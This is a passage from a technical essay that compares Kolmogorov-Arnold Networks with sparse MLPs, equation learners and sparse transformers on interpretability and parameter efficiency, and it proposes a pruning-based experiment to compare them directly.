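On a bounded range of inputs, any such MLP can be converted to a KAN of the same width and at most twice the depth, with only two grid intervals per edge. For ordinary ReLU, one KAN layer with straight-line functions on its edges can compute an MLP layer's weighted sums. A second layer can apply ReLU to each sum, since ReLU consists of two straight pieces. This second layer needs just one active edge per node, so a sparse MLP becomes a KAN that is almost as sparse.

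The opposite conversion requires a larger network. A KAN of width $W$ with splines of degree $k$ on $G$ intervals becomes an MLP of width $(G+2k+1)W^2$, again with at most twice the depth. For example, a KAN of width 5 with cubic splines on five intervals becomes an MLP of width 300. Wang and colleagues point out that the parameter count grows like $G^2W^4L$ for an MLP with $L$ layers, but only like $GW^2L$ for the KAN. They take this as a sign that KANs with fine grids may represent some functions more efficiently.

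That argument assumes a dense MLP. Two neighbouring rows of 300 nodes have 90,000 possible connections, but the converted network can leave most of them out. Each of the 300 nodes computes one piece of one edge function, so it needs one input and contributes to one sum. With five summing nodes between the wide rows, each KAN layer needs 300 incoming and 300 outgoing connections, or 24 per original edge. The number of nonzero weights then grows like $GW^2L$, as it does for the KAN. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a sparse MLP to be much larger than a KAN.

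Wang and colleagues also state that the conversion is not exact for edge functions with the usual SiLU term, because no finite set of polynomial pieces equals SiLU. They say the width of 300 is the smallest possible if every edge has its own grid and the MLP uses one hidden layer per KAN layer, but they don't know whether a deeper MLP could be smaller.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* cites the ReLU form of an edge function as support for viewing KANs as structured and interpretable MLPs. The structure follows from the formula, but interpretability takes another step because, as with PowerMLP, no single node looks like a sine. If each node receives only one input, the reader can add up the contributions of all the nodes that receive $x$ and plot the total against $x$, which recovers the curve that a KAN would have shown on its edge. So a sparse MLP can be as readable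 as a KAN, provided that each node has only one input and the reader plots these sums.

### KANs as networks that are already sparse

Liu and colleagues write that KANs are "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs". In the abstract of *Symbolic Regression, Sparsification, and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Ruehle, one of Liu's co-authors, describes KANs as neural networks that have undergone "a principled sparsification", and says this explains why they are easier to interpret and need fewer parameters. He also says they have fewer polysemantic neurons, nodes that respond to several unrelated things.

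The abstract does not state the argument, but the conversion suggests one. In the example with five nodes per row, each of the 300 hidden nodes in the converted KAN connects to only one of the five inputs, whereas a dense MLP would connect each hidden node to all five. The converted KAN therefore lacks 80% of these connections before training begins, and pruning removes more.

In his slides, Ruehle attributes the improved interpretability of KANs to sparsification, pruning and visualization, all of which can also be used with MLPs. If he is right, KANs are readable largely because they are sparse. The claim that KANs need fewer parameters can only hold if the KAN needs a much smaller shape than the MLP.

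### Training and pruning the sparse MLP

A small MLP trained from scratch would be a poor baseline for a pruned KAN, because training can fail to find a solution the network can represent. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) discusses an example from 2021, when Springer and Kenyon trained small networks to predict Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule decides which cells on a grid live or die at each step. A minimal ReLU network can represent the rule, but only 3 of 64 training runs found it. The success rate rose above one half only for networks several times wider than necessary.

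The paper offers a possible explanation in Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains many small ones, a few of which happen to start with values from which training succeeds. A network built at the minimal size has only one chance at such values. KANs can have the same problem. In one of the mobility-edge examples, the final shape worked well only when it came from pruning a larger network. A fair comparison should therefore start with large networks of both kinds and prune them.

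Pruning the two kinds of network in the same way is also harder than it sounds. Many methods delete an MLP's smallest weights, but the sizes of these weights are partly arbitrary. Suppose a ReLU node has an incoming weight of 2, no bias and an outgoing weight of 0.02. Changing both weights to 0.2 leaves every prediction unchanged. But if weights below 0.05 are deleted, the first version loses its outgoing connection, while the second keeps both connections.

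*Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons* counts the independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the predictions of either architecture. In the experiment, the count for a ReLU network with four inputs and five hidden nodes was 25, equal to the number of incoming weights and biases. Setting one weight to zero left the count at 25, because a small change to that weight would still have affected the predictions. Shifting one node's bias so far that the node never became active reduced the count to 20.

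A KAN edge with 16 spline coefficients behaved similarly. Setting one coefficient to zero did not change the count, while keeping the data away from one of the bumps reduced it to 15. In a related experiment on a single edge, the size of a coefficient barely predicted how strongly the output responded to changes in it, once the paper controlled for how much the data activated that bump (correlation 0.01 ± 0.10). The paper tests this local sensitivity, not the quality of pruned networks, but its results give good reason to judge connections in both networks by their effect on predictions.

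Even with the same capacity, KANs and MLPs may learn different functions first. MLPs usually learn slow variations before fast ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Wang and colleagues show mathematically that a single-layer KAN largely avoids it, and they find experimental evidence that deeper KANs do too. They suggest that this also helps explain why KANs overfit noisy data more easily. A test would probably favour KANs if it used only rapidly oscillating formulas, and MLPs if it used only smooth formulas and noisy data.

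### Small MLPs on the knot data

The closest thing to a small MLP rival comes from the knot data. The 60-parameter MLP mentioned earlier came from a group at Georgia Tech, and Liu and colleagues describe the result in a note as public but unpublished. That group, SHI Labs, lists these results with its code:

| Network | Parameters with 17 inputs | Accuracy with 17 inputs | Accuracy with three inputs |
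|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP | 190,214 | 78% | 78% |
| KAN | 200 | 81.6% | 78.2% |
| MLP, two hidden rows of three | 122 | 81.60% | 81.69% |
| MLP, two hidden rows of two | 84 | 81.33% | 80.44% |

With three inputs, the smallest MLP has 56 parameters, so it may be the one in the note. The parameter count for DeepMind's network is also lower than the 300,000 that Liu and colleagues give, and it exactly matches the count for a network with three hidden layers of 300 nodes.

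These results remove the KAN's apparent advantage in accuracy per parameter on this problem. The two small MLPs may have been somewhat lucky, since each result comes from one random seed and SHI Labs says it varied the seeds. More importantly, the MLPs are small but dense, and they were scored only on accuracy. Nobody extracted a formula from them, so the results don't show whether an MLP would have led mathematicians to the slope formula more easily than the KAN did.

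### Sparse networks with named functions

Equation learners are closer in purpose to a pruned KAN. Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert introduced them in 2016, eight years before KANs in their current form. An equation learner has ordinary weights like an MLP, but different nodes apply different named functions, such as sine or cosine, and some nodes multiply two inputs. Training first fits the data without a penalty on the weights, then penalises large weights, and finally fixes the smallest weights at zero while the others continue to adjust. The remaining connections can be written out as a formula without a separate symbolification step.

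Martius and Lampert judged their networks mainly by extrapolation, meaning predictions for inputs outside the training range. This test is demanding because a wrong formula often fits well inside the range and fails outside it. They also compared the extracted formulas with the true ones. Their original networks could not represent division, which Sahoo, Lampert and Martius added in 2018.

An equation learner with an exponential added to its functions could represent the running example with six connections: one into the sine, two into a product node that computes $y\times y$, two into the exponential and one to the output. This is twice as many as in the pruned KAN, but the formula is the same. The user of an equation learner has to choose the functions before training, whereas a KAN user can choose them after looking at the learned curves. This could be an advantage of KANs, but we would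 need to compare the two methods on the same problems to know how often it leads to a better formula.

An MLP can also use learned curves like a KAN's, but on its nodes instead of its edges. Yu and colleagues found that such an MLP matched KANs at fitting formulas. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes* (2024) gives every MLP node its own adjustable function for a more balanced comparison with KANs. Pruning these networks would show whether curves have to be on the edges to be useful for extracting formulas.

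### Sparse networks without named functions

Two other lines of work make networks readable through sparsity alone. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark proposed brain-inspired modular training. They gave every node of an MLP a position in space and penalised long connections more heavily than short ones. They also occasionally swapped nodes when this shortened the connections. The trained networks had few connections, and nodes that worked together often ended up next to each other.

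Liu, Gan and Tegmark applied this to simple formulas, arithmetic and symmetry problems, and handwritten digits, among other tasks. In the small examples, separate parts of a calculation appeared as separate modules in a plot of the network. They judged this largely by eye, so the results are good evidence that a sparse MLP can reveal which inputs belong together, but not evidence about recovering the formula itself. Such groupings are also much of what a pruned KAN shows before symbolification. Liu and Tegmark co-wrote the original KAN paper a year later, so it is a little surprising that its Feynman test did not include a sparse MLP.

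In a much larger experiment, published in November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers, the usual networks for language, with almost all weights fixed at zero. They looked for the smallest part of each network that could still do a simple task, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same kind of mark that opened it. These parts were on average about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of dense transformers with similar overall performance. To check them, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other nodes with their averages and tested whether the network could still do the task.

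This experiment varies sparsity while keeping the type of node the same, unlike the comparisons of KANs with dense MLPs. It suggests that sparsity can make a network considerably easier to understand even without learned curves. But the experiment produced a description of an algorithm for handling text, not an equation, and circuit size is only an indirect measure of how well people understand a circuit. The sparse transformers also needed far more computation than dense ones of similar ability.

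### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have pruned KANs and MLPs by the same rule and compared the formulas extracted from them. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* removed the same fraction of KAN edges and MLP nodes and found similar increases in prediction error, but it compared nothing else, and its networks were far too large for people to interpret.

A direct test could compare four architectures: spline KANs, ReLU MLPs, MLPs with a learned spline on each node, and equation learners. The experimenter would start with a large network of each kind, prune it, and keep both the dense and the pruned versions. The target formulas should not all suit one architecture. In the running example, each input first passes through its own curve, which is ideal for a KAN. A formula such as $\sin(3x+2y-z)$ applies one curve to a weighted sum, which suits an MLP with curves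 on its nodes. Some of the data should also contain noise and irrelevant inputs.

Every architecture would get the same number of trial settings, perhaps 50, and the best setting for each would be chosen using validation data. The final runs would use new random seeds, perhaps 20 for each formula. Each pruning step would delete the connection whose removal raises the validation error least after a short refit, until only a few connections remain. Recording the error after each step would let researchers compare the networks at equal numbers of active connections, parameters or FLOPs, without deciding in advance which of these is fairest.

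Description length, the number of bits needed to write down a model, would be a useful fourth measure. If each fitted number takes 16 bits, the three spline edges of the running example take 480 bits and the ReLU MLP takes 3,008. The KAN with named functions takes 192 bits for its 12 constants, plus about 10 to choose three functions from a library of ten. Choosing from a library of 1,000 functions would take about 30 bits, so a larger library increases the description length. A full count would also include the bits needed to list which connections remain.

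Symbolification should use the same operator library for every network that does not already contain named functions. For the ReLU MLP, the experimenter would first add up the contributions of nodes that receive the same single input, as described above, and then fit named functions to the sums. Otherwise the MLP would fail because its nodes were plotted separately.

Four scores would then matter:

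- The prediction error, both inside and outside the training range.
- The share of runs with exact recovery, which an algebra program can check.
- The share of pairs of seeds that give equivalent formulas.
- The share of people who, without knowing the target, can write down the formula or correctly predict how the output changes with an input, after 15 minutes with a plot of the network.

The last score takes the most effort to obtain, but it is the only one that measures readability directly. If the pruned ReLU MLPs did as well as the pruned KANs, sparsity would explain most of the KANs' advantage. If only the MLPs with splines on their nodes did as well, learned curves would matter, but it would not matter whether they were on edges or nodes. The case for KANs would be strongest if they recovered more formulas than both kinds of MLP and equation learners with the same library.
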